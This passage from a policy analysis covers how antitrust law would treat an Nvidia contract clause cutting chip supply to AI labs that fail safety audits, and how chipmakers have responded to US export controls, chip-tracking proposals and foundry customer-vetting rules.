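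Two of the conditions are secret. The public ones include supply on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms and compatibility with other companies' products, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Nvidia/Mellanox*. Caixin Global (2020) reported that Nvidia and Mellanox also had to avoid "forced selling" and unreasonable conditions on deals with Chinese customers. The regulator could well treat a safety clause as an unreasonable condition.

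The regulator opened an investigation in December 2024 and nine months later made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken both the merger conditions and China's antitrust law. It did not specify which conditions, and the possible sanctions include fines, business restrictions and forced asset sales, according to JURIST's *China finds Nvidia violated antimonopoly law in preliminary probe*. Nvidia told investors that the findings concerned its compliance with US export controls, which made it supply weaker products to China. The regulator had not announced a final finding by December 2026. Nvidia has been able to apply for release from the conditions since April, but they bind it until the regulator removes them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia agreed not to move key tech to US*.

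The dispute matters a great deal for a worldwide safety clause but little for one aimed at American labs, because the conditions at issue protect customers in China. If Nvidia's explanation is right, complying with US law did not protect it in China, so a voluntary clause would protect it even less. Exempting Chinese buyers would solve the legal problem, but some frontier developers would then not be bound by the clause.

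### The current inquiries into Nvidia

The US Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia since the Biden administration. Stan (2026) reports in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the inquiry covers Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other companies and how it sells chips, including whether it pressured buyers. By October 2026, officials were also asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a main distribution point for AI models. They were reportedly also examining a $20 billion deal with the chip company Groq, in which Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its top executives instead of buying the company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that officials want to know if Nvidia did this to avoid a merger review.

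France's competition authority is probably closer to a decision. Its investigators raided Nvidia's local offices in September 2023, and in July 2026 its chief investigator said the inquiry was "nearing the end" but gave no date for a ruling (Stanciuc (2026), in *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). The authority warned in a 2024 study that AI developers depend on Nvidia's CUDA software. It remains interested in chips and other AI inputs, which were the subject of a G7 summit of competition authorities that France hosted in December (Autorité de la concurrence (2026), in *La France accueille le Sommet des autorités de concurrence du G7*).

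The European Commission's best-known decisions on Nvidia concern mergers. In December 2024 it cleared Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, which makes software for sharing GPUs among users. Reuters reported that month that the Commission had also asked Nvidia's customers and rivals whether Nvidia bundled its products.

LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reports that the financing Nvidia arranges to help smaller cloud providers buy its chips could also expose it to an antitrust suit.

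Given these inquiries, a cautious lawyer would advise Nvidia to wait. Officials who are already asking whether Nvidia pressures its buyers would probably see a new power to suspend those buyers as further pressure. A finding that Nvidia is dominant would also help any lab that later sued over being refused chips.

### Three versions of the sample clause

Whether the sample clause would survive an antitrust challenge depends heavily on who decides that a lab has failed and which suppliers take part. No court has ruled on a clause like this, so the table gives our own assessment of each version.

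| Version | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia alone, relying on an independent audit | Probably lawful | Uncertain |
| Nvidia alone, judging labs itself | Open to serious challenge | Probably unlawful |
| Nvidia, AMD and Google together | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful |

Suppose Nvidia adds a clause to its sales contracts that requires every buyer above a stated size to pass an independent safety audit. It publishes the clause a year ahead and uses a standard written by an outside body. If a lab fails the audit, loses its deliveries and sues in the United States, it has to show harm to competition as well as to itself. That is nearly impossible in the market for AI chips, because the lab's orders would go to AMD or Google and strengthen Nvidia's rivals. The lab would do better to argue that losing a leading developer weakens competition in AI models. Nvidia could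 answer that it treats every lab alike and that the lab can return by passing the audit. *Colgate*, *Intergraph* and *Qualcomm* all favour Nvidia.

In Europe, *Hilti* would apply to the same clause. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the largest models to test them and reduce serious risks, and the Commission enforces it. A clause that requires only proof of compliance with that law would be easier to defend than one that goes further, because Nvidia would not be inventing its own standard. Even then, Nvidia would have to explain why it acted itself instead of reporting the lab to the Commission. Briefly suspending supply until the lab submitted its report would be legally safer than cutting the lab off completely.

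**Nvidia judges the labs itself.** Suppose Nvidia's own staff decide which labs are unsafe, and they suspend a competitor of OpenAI and Anthropic, in both of which Nvidia has agreed to invest. Even if the clause is otherwise identical, the suspended lab can argue that Nvidia acted to raise the value of its stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. If the lab had recently ordered TPUs, it would add a *Lorain Journal* claim. Nvidia might still win in the United States, where owning shares in a customer's rival does not make a refusal illegal. But a judge would probably let the case reach discovery, where Nvidia would have to hand over internal messages. One message about protecting an investment could discredit Nvidia's safety rationale, as the parts manager's testimony discredited Kodak's stated reason. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. In Europe, the unequal treatment of comparable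 labs would probably be enough to make the clause unlawful.

**Several suppliers act together.** If Nvidia, AMD and Google promised one another to refuse any lab that failed the audit, the lab would have little need to prove a bad motive. The group would control nearly all the chips a frontier lab can buy, and *Northwest Wholesale* allows a court to condemn a refusal by such a group without a full inquiry. Google would also help decide whether its competitors in AI models get chips. The suppliers could argue that a shared audit is a useful product standard, and a sympathetic court might consider that argument under the rule of reason. They could not rely on the argument that less competition means safer AI, because the engineers made much the same argument in 1978 and lost. Article 101 of the EU treaty, which bans anticompetitive agreements, would be another obstacle.

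The law therefore hinders the most effective arrangement. AMD has reason to adopt a condition only if it knows that Nvidia will too, and exchanging promises to do so creates the legal risk. AMD may lawfully copy Nvidia's published clause on its own initiative, but it can't first get Nvidia's promise to keep the clause.

### Standards, clearance and exemptions

Suppliers could avoid most of the antitrust risk by agreeing only on how to measure safety. A standards body would publish the audit, and each supplier would decide alone whether to require it. Courts generally tolerate such bodies if their procedures are open and the standard rests on expert judgement, but not if interested companies capture them. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's annual meeting with 230 people to vote down a plastic alternative, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that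 antitrust law applied to what they had done. Brand-name drug makers have likewise cited safety rules to keep generic rivals out. A chip standard drafted mainly by Nvidia engineers would invite the same suspicion.

Suppliers can also ask the Justice Department for a "business review letter", which states whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The letter does not bind courts, state governments or private plaintiffs. Several of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts recommended such letters or general guidance for AI safety agreements, and most opposed a formal exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks frontier AI companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

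Private plaintiffs have already brought an antitrust suit, which in September 2026 accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development in a way that could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Informal White House support would not be a defence, since the Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that officials knew of it and approved.

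Only legislation can remove the risk in the United States. A House amendment of June 2026 would have protected companies that exchanged information to coordinate a delay in AI development, if they first notified the Attorney General and the FTC. Either could have ended the protection by finding that the companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition (U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026)). Senators also sought a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

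A bipartisan bill introduced in July goes further and would protect the agreements themselves, with notice only to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division (U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026)). Its sponsors presented it mainly as a defence against foreign attempts to copy American models (Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026)), but its wording could cover chip suppliers. It applies to any two or more private entities that agree to limit the training, use or release of AI to reduce listed risks. These include mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, much like the tests in the sample clause. The bill excludes boycotts from its protection for sharing information, but not from its protection for agreements to limit AI.

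Suppliers would still have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they did had another purpose. Nvidia's investments would make that hard to prove. The Attorney General could seek to stop an agreement by showing that it was likely to increase the overall risk. The notices would stay secret, so a refused lab might not learn what the suppliers had told the government about it. An American exemption would have no effect on EU or Chinese law.

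The bill's prospects look poor for now. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration dismissed their request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Critics of big technology companies also distrust the request, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

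A law requiring suppliers to apply a safety condition would protect them better than an exemption, because a company obeying a federal statute is not making a private choice to restrain trade. Suppliers may lobby for such a law together. American courts have protected joint lobbying since 1961, even by competitors who hope to profit from the result.

### A ruling that would settle the doubt

The most useful American decision would come from a case in which a lab failed a neutral audit, lost its chip supply and sued to restore it. An appeals court would have to decide whether *Intergraph* still applies when the customer designs its own chips and the supplier releases its own models. If the court refused to restore supply on those facts, every chipmaker's lawyers could approve an audit clause. The suit over the alleged slowdown might clarify what competitors may do together, but only if the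 judge considers the question of safety. If the judge dismissed the suit for lack of evidence that the labs agreed on anything, the law would not change.

In Europe, the French decision may establish whether Nvidia is dominant, and therefore whether Article 102 applies to its terms of sale. It probably won't address safety. To settle that question, the Court of Justice would have to decide whether *Hilti* still prevents a dominant company from acting on a danger when the responsible officials have the power to deal with it but have not done so.

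## How chipmakers have responded to export restrictions

US export controls on AI chips are the best evidence of how suppliers behave when a public rule costs them sales. Since 2022, Nvidia and AMD have said they obey the rules in force. They have also designed chips to fall just inside the limits and campaigned against several proposals to tighten them.

### Chips designed to fit the limits

The rules of October 2022 restricted a chip only if it reached both of two limits. The first was a processing power score of 4,800. The score was the number of operations a chip could perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it was working on. Nvidia's A100 can perform 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scored 624 × 8 = 4,992. The second limit was on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters when thousands of them train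 one model. It was set at 600 gigabytes a second, which is exactly the A100's speed.

About a month later, Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese buyers. It had the A100's processing power but slower links, which ran at 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia later slowed the H100's links as well and called that version the H800.

In October 2023 the government closed this gap by dropping the link-speed test. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which an exporter had to notify the government before selling a chip to China.

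| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800, for China | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3.4 |
| H800, for China | about 15,800 | 400 | 3.4 |
| H20, for China | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |

The H20 had only 15% of the H100's processing power, but its memory was faster. Memory speed often determines how quickly a chip can run a finished model, so the H20 was poor for training but good for serving users. The licence requirement of April 2025 halted H20 sales for a time. It also covered AMD's chip for China, the MI308, and AMD took a charge of about $800 million. A year earlier, the Commerce Department had reportedly told AMD that a previous version of its chip was still too powerful to sell without a licence.

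The redesigns were legal because the new chips stayed within the government's published limits. Nvidia also said that buyers could not reprogramme the A800 to exceed those limits. But the redesigns undercut the purpose of the controls. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers wrote software to make up for the chips' slower links. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit, she would restrict it the next day, but Nvidia could sell the H20 until April 2025.

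A safety condition with a numerical threshold would encourage the same response. If it covered only data centres above a certain size, for instance, a supplier could sell a careless lab chips for two data centres just under that size. Whoever wrote the condition would have to apply the threshold to a lab's total number of chips and be ready to revise it quickly.

### The attack on the AI Diffusion Rule

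The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office. The rule extended chip controls from a group of restricted countries to most of the world. Eighteen close allies could still buy freely, but most other countries, including India and Switzerland, would each face a cap of roughly 50,000 advanced GPUs over two years.

A company could buy beyond the cap if it qualified as a trusted buyer, which required meeting security standards for its data centres. The rule also restricted exports of the most capable closed models. It therefore made some supply depend on how buyers secured their AI, so it is probably closer to a safety condition than any other US chip rule.

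Nvidia attacked the rule the day it was released. Ned Finkle, its head of government affairs, called the rule a "regulatory morass" that officials had drafted in secret, and said it would weaken American competitiveness without improving security. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, complained that the government had rushed the rule through without consulting the industry. Finkle's statement rejected the whole rule and did not offer to keep the security standards and drop the caps.

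Anthropic wanted the government to keep the rule and tighten it. It cited cases of people smuggling chips in false pregnancy bumps and alongside live lobsters, which Nvidia dismissed as "tall tales". In May 2025, two days before buyers and sellers had to start complying, the Trump administration announced it was scrapping the rule. Many others, including Microsoft and several of the countries facing caps, had also opposed the rule, so it is hard to say how much Nvidia's campaign mattered.

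### The GAIN AI Act and Nvidia's lobbying

The GAIN AI Act, which Republican senator Jim Banks introduced in 2025, would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China or other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of that year's defence bill. Amazon and Microsoft, which buy many chips, reportedly supported it.

Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, so the act addressed a problem that did not exist. It also portrayed the act as the work of "doomers", people who fear that AI could destroy humanity. On December 3, 2025, Huang met President Trump and, separately, Republican senators, according to Fortune (2025). The National (2025) reported that he pushed the senators to remove a provision that would make sales to China harder. He told reporters that American companies should get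 "the best and the most and first", but he opposed a law requiring it, according to Benzinga's *Nvidia CEO Huang Blasts Proposed State AI Laws Moments After Trump Meeting*. Congress left the act out of the final bill.

Even if Nvidia already served American buyers first, the act would have left it few chips to sell to China during a shortage, because American buyers would have wanted almost all of them. Without a shortage, the act might have added little more than paperwork. Nvidia's opposition therefore makes more sense if it expected the shortage to last.

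In its federal disclosures, Nvidia reported spending about $640,000 on lobbying in 2024 and just under $5 million in 2025, which is less than six minutes of sales at its October 2026 rate. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Banks told Huang at the December 2026 hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill. Banks was probably attributing a whole year's lobbying to one bill, since disclosures do not divide spending by bill.

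The disclosures also leave out other means of influence. Senator Chris Van Hollen said at the hearing that Nvidia had given $25 million to Trump's ballroom project, according to the transcript in Decoding Fox News' *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (2026). That is five times what the company spent on lobbying in 2025. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, complained in a statement on the committee's website that Huang had attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago and a private dinner with Republican senators while declining to testify in public. A smaller supplier could match Nvidia's lobbying budget but could hardly get the same access to politicians.

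### "No kill switches" and the dispute over tracking

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require checks on the location of exported AI chips. Three months later, Nvidia published a statement by its chief security officer, David Reber, opposing kill switches and backdoors.

Reber wrote that GPUs run in medical scanners, air-traffic systems and self-driving cars, and that a hidden control in all of them would give hackers a single point to attack. The industry had rushed to repair Spectre and Meltdown, two serious flaws in processors, and he argued that it would be perverse to add a flaw on purpose. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. NVIDIA was willing to offer monitoring software if it ran with the user's "knowledge and consent".

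This argument is strong against a switch that disables chips but much weaker against a location check, because a chip that signs a message to prove where it is gives the recipient no control over the chip. Reber was also addressing Chinese regulators, who had summoned Nvidia the week before over suspected backdoors in the H20 and were unlikely to welcome American tracking either.

The industry also objected on technical grounds. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the Chip Security Act, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him they could do the tracking. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker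 Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

Foster wants the act to pass, and his word is the only evidence of what Nvidia told him. The two accounts do not quite contradict each other, because the association speaks for many companies besides Nvidia, and an engineer may think a method possible before anyone has tried it on millions of chips. But the draft act would also accept inspections of data centres or written statements from companies, neither of which requires untested technology.

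Nvidia's conduct has since supported Foster's account. It now requires foreign neoclouds to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which already estimates where GPUs are. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, which is most of what the act's sponsors want to know.

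### The 2026 defence bill

Congress passes a defence bill every year, so lawmakers like to attach other measures to it. In July 2026 they moved to add three chip bills, and Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Faisal describes what each would do by December:

- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The act also covers Chinese companies that use such chips remotely in foreign data centres.
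- The Chip Security Act would tell the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines. Negotiators softened it, so that companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing a ban.

By September Nvidia and AMD were pressing the White House and senior Commerce officials to remove or weaken the first two. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the companies argued broad limits would speed up China's efforts to make its own chips and close a large market to American companies. The same approach had worked against the GAIN AI Act.

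In early November, news outlets reported an affair between Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, the founder of Megaspeed, who was suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang does not believe she is a Chinese asset. Lawmakers and campaigners told Reuters that the news made the chip measures more likely to pass (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026)).

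On December 3, shortly before he chaired the hearing with Huang, Senator Tim Scott agreed to attach all three bills to the defense bill. According to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), this was the first time he had signalled support for them. He was the last negotiator whose approval they needed. The final text was due within days, but both chambers still had to vote on it, so the bills could still change.

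### How the chipmakers' reasons have held up

The chipmakers' oldest argument is that sales to China pay for research that keeps American companies ahead. This is plausible in principle, since chips cost a lot to design and little to copy. But Nvidia's research budget grew from $5.3 billion in the year to January 2022 to $12.9 billion three years later, while China's share of its revenue fell from about a quarter to 13%. The AI boom elsewhere more than made up for the sales lost to the restrictions. AMD was less able to absorb the loss, and its $800 million charge equalled about an eighth of its 2024 research spending.

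Chipmakers also argue that keeping American chips out of China helps Chinese rivals. In May 2025 Huang told investors that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition only strengthened them, a remark that Senator Ruben Gallego read back to him at the hearing (Decoding Fox News). Events since then partly support him. The research firm Bernstein expects Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market to fall from about 40% in 2025 to 8% by the end of 2026, with Huawei reaching about 50%, according to Mills. But a larger market share doesn't mean Huawei can make enough good chips to replace what China has lost. China was also subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, so some of Huawei's growth would have happened anyway.

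The argument about dependence is that if Chinese developers build on Nvidia's chips and CUDA software, Washington keeps some leverage over them and Huawei has fewer users to help it improve. Chinese developers do seem to prefer Nvidia. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train a model on Huawei's chips, then returned to Nvidia's for training.

But China's government can refuse to let its companies become dependent. When Washington agreed in the summer of 2025 to license the H20 again, Beijing discouraged companies from buying it. In September 2026 China's industry ministry reportedly asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others for their plans to buy one Nvidia workstation GPU, which would help it ration such purchases. Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, disagreed with Nvidia and urged senators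 to preserve America's lead through export controls. The evidence so far suggests that neither side can get all it hopes for, since Chinese developers have made strong models despite the controls and China has kept building up Huawei even with chip sales.

### The change of tone after November 2026

Nvidia changed its tone after the scandal. When Huang announced the compulsory tracking on November 30, he said the company was "working with Congress and the Administration" (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Makes Foreign Neoclouds Track GPUs With Fleet Intelligence*). Nvidia also promised to apply new US rules on remote access to its servers worldwide (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board set up a committee to oversee export controls.

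Three days later Huang told senators that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply fully. He conceded that no company could stop smuggling alone, which contrasts with the earlier dismissal of smuggling accounts as "tall tales". He also said that, as a principle, America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. The GAIN AI Act would have written much the same principle into law.

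The scandal can't explain all of this, because Tom's Hardware carried a report of tighter tracking in Southeast Asia by November 6, apparently before the news about Alice Huang. Jensen Huang had not given up his underlying argument either, since the first principle in his statement was that the world should build its AI on American technology. Nvidia did not say when the tracking requirement would start.

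By then Nvidia also had less to lose. In 2025 Huang had valued the Chinese market for AI chips at about $50 billion a year. By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 there and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China. It had still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in the October quarter, about 2% of its total revenue. A ban on Blackwell chips would cost it sales it might never have made, while open resistance could have brought subpoenas and harsher rules. Those reasons would have been enough for Nvidia to become more cooperative, though it may have done so because it had changed its mind.

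### From whole countries to one reckless buyer

A company can sensibly oppose a ban on selling to China and still be willing to refuse to sell to a dangerous lab. A country ban removes a whole market, perhaps permanently, and protects a foreign rival from competition at home, while refusing one American lab during a shortage might cost Nvidia nothing.

Most of Nvidia's objections to export restrictions are weaker when applied to refusing to supply a lab in California. That refusal would not help Huawei or affect China's dependence on American technology, and it would reduce the money for research only if the chips went unsold. The security objection would still apply to a condition built into the hardware, but not to a clause in a contract.

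When export rules cost them sales, chipmakers followed the wording but designed products that got around the purpose. When a new rule threatened a large market, Nvidia used its chief executive's time and its access to the White House to fight it. It accepted tracking once resistance had begun to hurt the company. Based on this record, a government that wanted chipmakers to apply a safety condition could probably expect them to obey, but it should also expect them to lobby over the wording and look for what they could still sell.

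This record may make chipmakers look worse than they are, because companies publicise the rules they oppose and rarely mention those they accept. It also can't show whether Nvidia believes its own arguments, since its stated beliefs about exports to China have nearly always matched its commercial interests.

Foster plans a bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check before the chip could connect. Nvidia will probably oppose it, and its objection to built-in controls is a serious one. Its response to a law that required only an auditor's report before a large delivery to an American lab would reveal more about its motives. Such a law would not directly help Chinese rivals or require a hidden switch in any chip, so if Nvidia fought it as hard as it fought the GAIN AI Act, the most likely reason would be to protect its sales.

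## Customer-vetting duties that governments have placed on foundries and chipmakers

US law already requires chip companies to investigate some of their customers. The main duty falls on foundries. The government created it in January 2025, after AI chips made by TSMC turned up at Huawei, which US rules had barred TSMC from supplying since 2020.

### How TSMC's chips reached Huawei

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. (A die is the bare piece of silicon that a packaging company turns into a finished chip.) TSMC had sold the dies to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which ordered them as its own product. In an August 2026 letter to the Commerce Department, John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, called Sophgo a front company for Huawei. He valued the wafers TSMC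 had made for Sophgo at roughly $500 million and put the number of dies in the millions. CSIS, a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated more than two million. Huawei's later 910C processor uses two such dies, so two million would be enough for a million processors. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei.

TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and reported the matter to the US government. It said it had not itself sold to Huawei since September 2020. It later dropped other customers, including PowerAIR of Singapore, over similar concerns. In January 2025 the United States added Sophgo to the Entity List.

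US law allows a fine of up to twice the value of an illegal export, which here would be about $1 billion. Moolenaar's letter still described that penalty as potential 22 months after the discovery. Bosch, the German engineering company, is to pay $36 million over $72 million of illicit sales to Huawei (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales*). At the same ratio, TSMC would pay $250 million, and even the maximum fine is only about three days of its 2025 revenue. The government can generally fine a company that broke export rules without knowing it, so Sophgo's deception would not fully excuse TSMC.

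Under the older guidance, foundries relied on what designers told them. The guidance treated a chip as suspicious if it had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, later concluded that smaller chips could also exceed the performance limits. BIS (2025) also found that some contracts forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's design file, and that a foundry may struggle to judge performance from the file even when it can analyse it. A designer could also order modest dies from the foundry, then have another company combine them into a powerful processor.

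### What the January 2025 rule presumes

The foundry due diligence rule reverses the burden of proof. It covers logic chips made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or anything more advanced. Those processes are about a decade old, so the rule reaches phone and car chips as well as AI processors. When a foundry or packaging company wants to ship such a chip, the rule presumes that it is a restricted AI chip meant for data centres. The shipper then has to get a licence wherever the rules require one for restricted chips, unless it can rebut the presumption in one of these ways:

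- The designer is one the government trusts, and vouches that the chip is not a restricted one.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on a government list confirms the same thing.

BIS chose the manufacturing process and the transistor count because suppliers can check both. A foundry knows which process it is using and can estimate the count by multiplying a die's area by the process's transistor density. The count includes every die in the finished package, so a designer cannot get under the limit by splitting a large processor into pieces. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit is due to rise to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

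Trusted designers are either "approved" or "authorised". Approved designers are on a government list that began with 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Broadcom and Meta. To choose them, officials looked at each company's ownership, its record on export controls and its ability to prevent "both the misuse and diversion of computing resources". Companies with a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo cannot join the list. Authorised designers have not been through this review, but they have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries and have no parent in an embargoed country. They qualify only if they agree to give the foundry information about themselves, which the foundry passes on to BIS.

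That information includes a vetting form. Its questions cover whether the designer is a legitimate business, whether it or anyone else in the deal appears on a US list of restricted parties, and whether the deal has suspicious features, such as a freight company named as the final destination or a buyer who seems to be paying too much. A "yes" that nobody can explain is a red flag that the foundry must investigate before it goes ahead.

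Every three months, foundries send BIS a form for each authorised designer, with contact details and the name, model and quantity of each restricted or presumed-restricted chip they sold. They do not file these reports on approved designers. BIS made foundries responsible for the reporting because many companies design these chips but only a few can make them.

### One order from Singapore

Suppose a small company headquartered in Singapore asks TSMC to make an AI chip. The die measures 400 square millimetres, and the process fits 100 million transistors per square millimetre, so the chip has 40 billion transistors.

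The process is far more advanced than 16 nanometres, so TSMC has to presume that the chip is restricted. The designer is too new to be on the approved list, and it cannot count as an authorised designer because Singapore is outside the two groups of allied countries that the rule names. TSMC or an approved packaging company could package the chip, but neither could truthfully confirm that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. TSMC therefore needs a licence or has to wait until the designer wins approval.

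If the company had its headquarters in Tokyo, it could fill in the vetting form, vouch for the chip's performance and get its order. TSMC would report the sale at the end of the quarter. The rule would treat the company differently, even if it were no more honest and the chip were identical, because BIS thinks companies in some countries are less likely to misstate what a chip can do.

Until November 2026, a 25-billion-transistor chip from the same Singapore company would have been easy to ship, because TSMC or an approved packaging company could have confirmed its transistor count. On November 19 the government removed both options for designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, as well as those in China and other countries of concern. These designers can now rely only on their own trusted status, according to the Korean newspaper ETNews (2026), which notes that small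 designers without that status had been the main users of those options.

The change is harsher for Chinese designers because they cannot obtain trusted status under the 2025 criteria. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* (Morales, 2026) reports that TSMC paused shipments to them within days, and that the rule threatened supplies of chips for phones, televisions and cars.

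The 2025 rule would probably have stopped Sophgo's order. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have vouched for its own dies, and TSMC could not have shipped them unpackaged to an unlisted packaging company. A more careful front company, with a Tokyo address and hidden Chinese owners, would have a better chance of getting its order filled, depending on the vetting form and how thoroughly TSMC checked the answers.

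### The industry association's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) sent BIS its objections in March 2025. Most concerned harmless chips that the presumption catches, and some were strong.

Foundries make test chips to check their own processes, and sometimes send them out for packaging before getting them back. The association wanted these chips exempted from the rule. The rule exists to catch designers who deceive foundries, which is not a good reason to refuse the exemption when the foundry is itself the designer.

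The association also asked for an exemption for shared prototype wafers, on which several customers split the cost of making small batches. It suggested that any limit BIS set should be 600 bare dies, or 10 wafers, per batch for each end user. BIS's worry that someone could later combine dies applies to prototypes too, but the association has the stronger case, because a buyer getting 600 dies at a time would need more than 3,300 batches to collect two million. The cap would still depend on vetting, since a smuggler could spread orders among many front companies.

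The request to exempt every chip with fewer than 10 billion transistors is weaker. Four dies with nine billion transistors each can be combined into a 36-billion-transistor processor, which is the workaround the rule was written to prevent. The association anticipated this and offered to exclude from the exemption small chips that have high-bandwidth memory or fast links to other dies. That compromise is reasonable, provided the foundry can tell what the packaging company will add later.

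Another complaint was that a foundry relying on a listed packaging company needs that company's confirmation before sending the wafers, when the company can only confirm what it plans to make. BIS in effect accepts this, because it vets these companies beforehand and can remove them from the list. A second confirmation after packaging would make the check more reliable at little cost.

The association also wanted BIS to leave out "dummy" transistors, which do no computing and only help the factory make an even surface. The foundry's estimate from area and density is rough, so this would matter only for chips close to the limit. The association also asked that approval of a US company cover its wholly owned subsidiaries anywhere in the world. This conflicts with the rule's reasoning, because BIS excludes Chinese companies partly on the grounds that Beijing could press them to give foundries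 false information. Staff at a subsidiary in China could face the same pressure, though those at a subsidiary in Ireland would not.

### Why the rule's status was uncertain until November 2026

The foundry rule depended on the AI Diffusion Rule from the same month. The foundry rule presumed that a chip was restricted, and the Diffusion Rule required a licence for restricted chips everywhere in the world. After the Trump administration decided in May 2025 not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, a foundry could argue that it needed no licence to send even a presumptively restricted chip to a designer in, say, Singapore.

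The Diffusion Rule had also moved an older licence requirement to a different part of the regulations. That requirement applies to buyers with headquarters or a parent company in China. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), companies asked whether it had lapsed too. On May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) answered that the requirement was still in force because it predated the Diffusion Rule. This settled the matter for buyers known to be Chinese-owned, but Sophgo had hidden who the real customer was.

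Moolenaar wrote his letter in August to have the remaining doubt removed. As far as he knew, TSMC and other foundries were still following the foundry rule, but he feared that one might stop, or might use the ambiguity as a defence if the government took action. He proposed either a short statement that the worldwide requirement still applied to foundries or a new rule to replace it.

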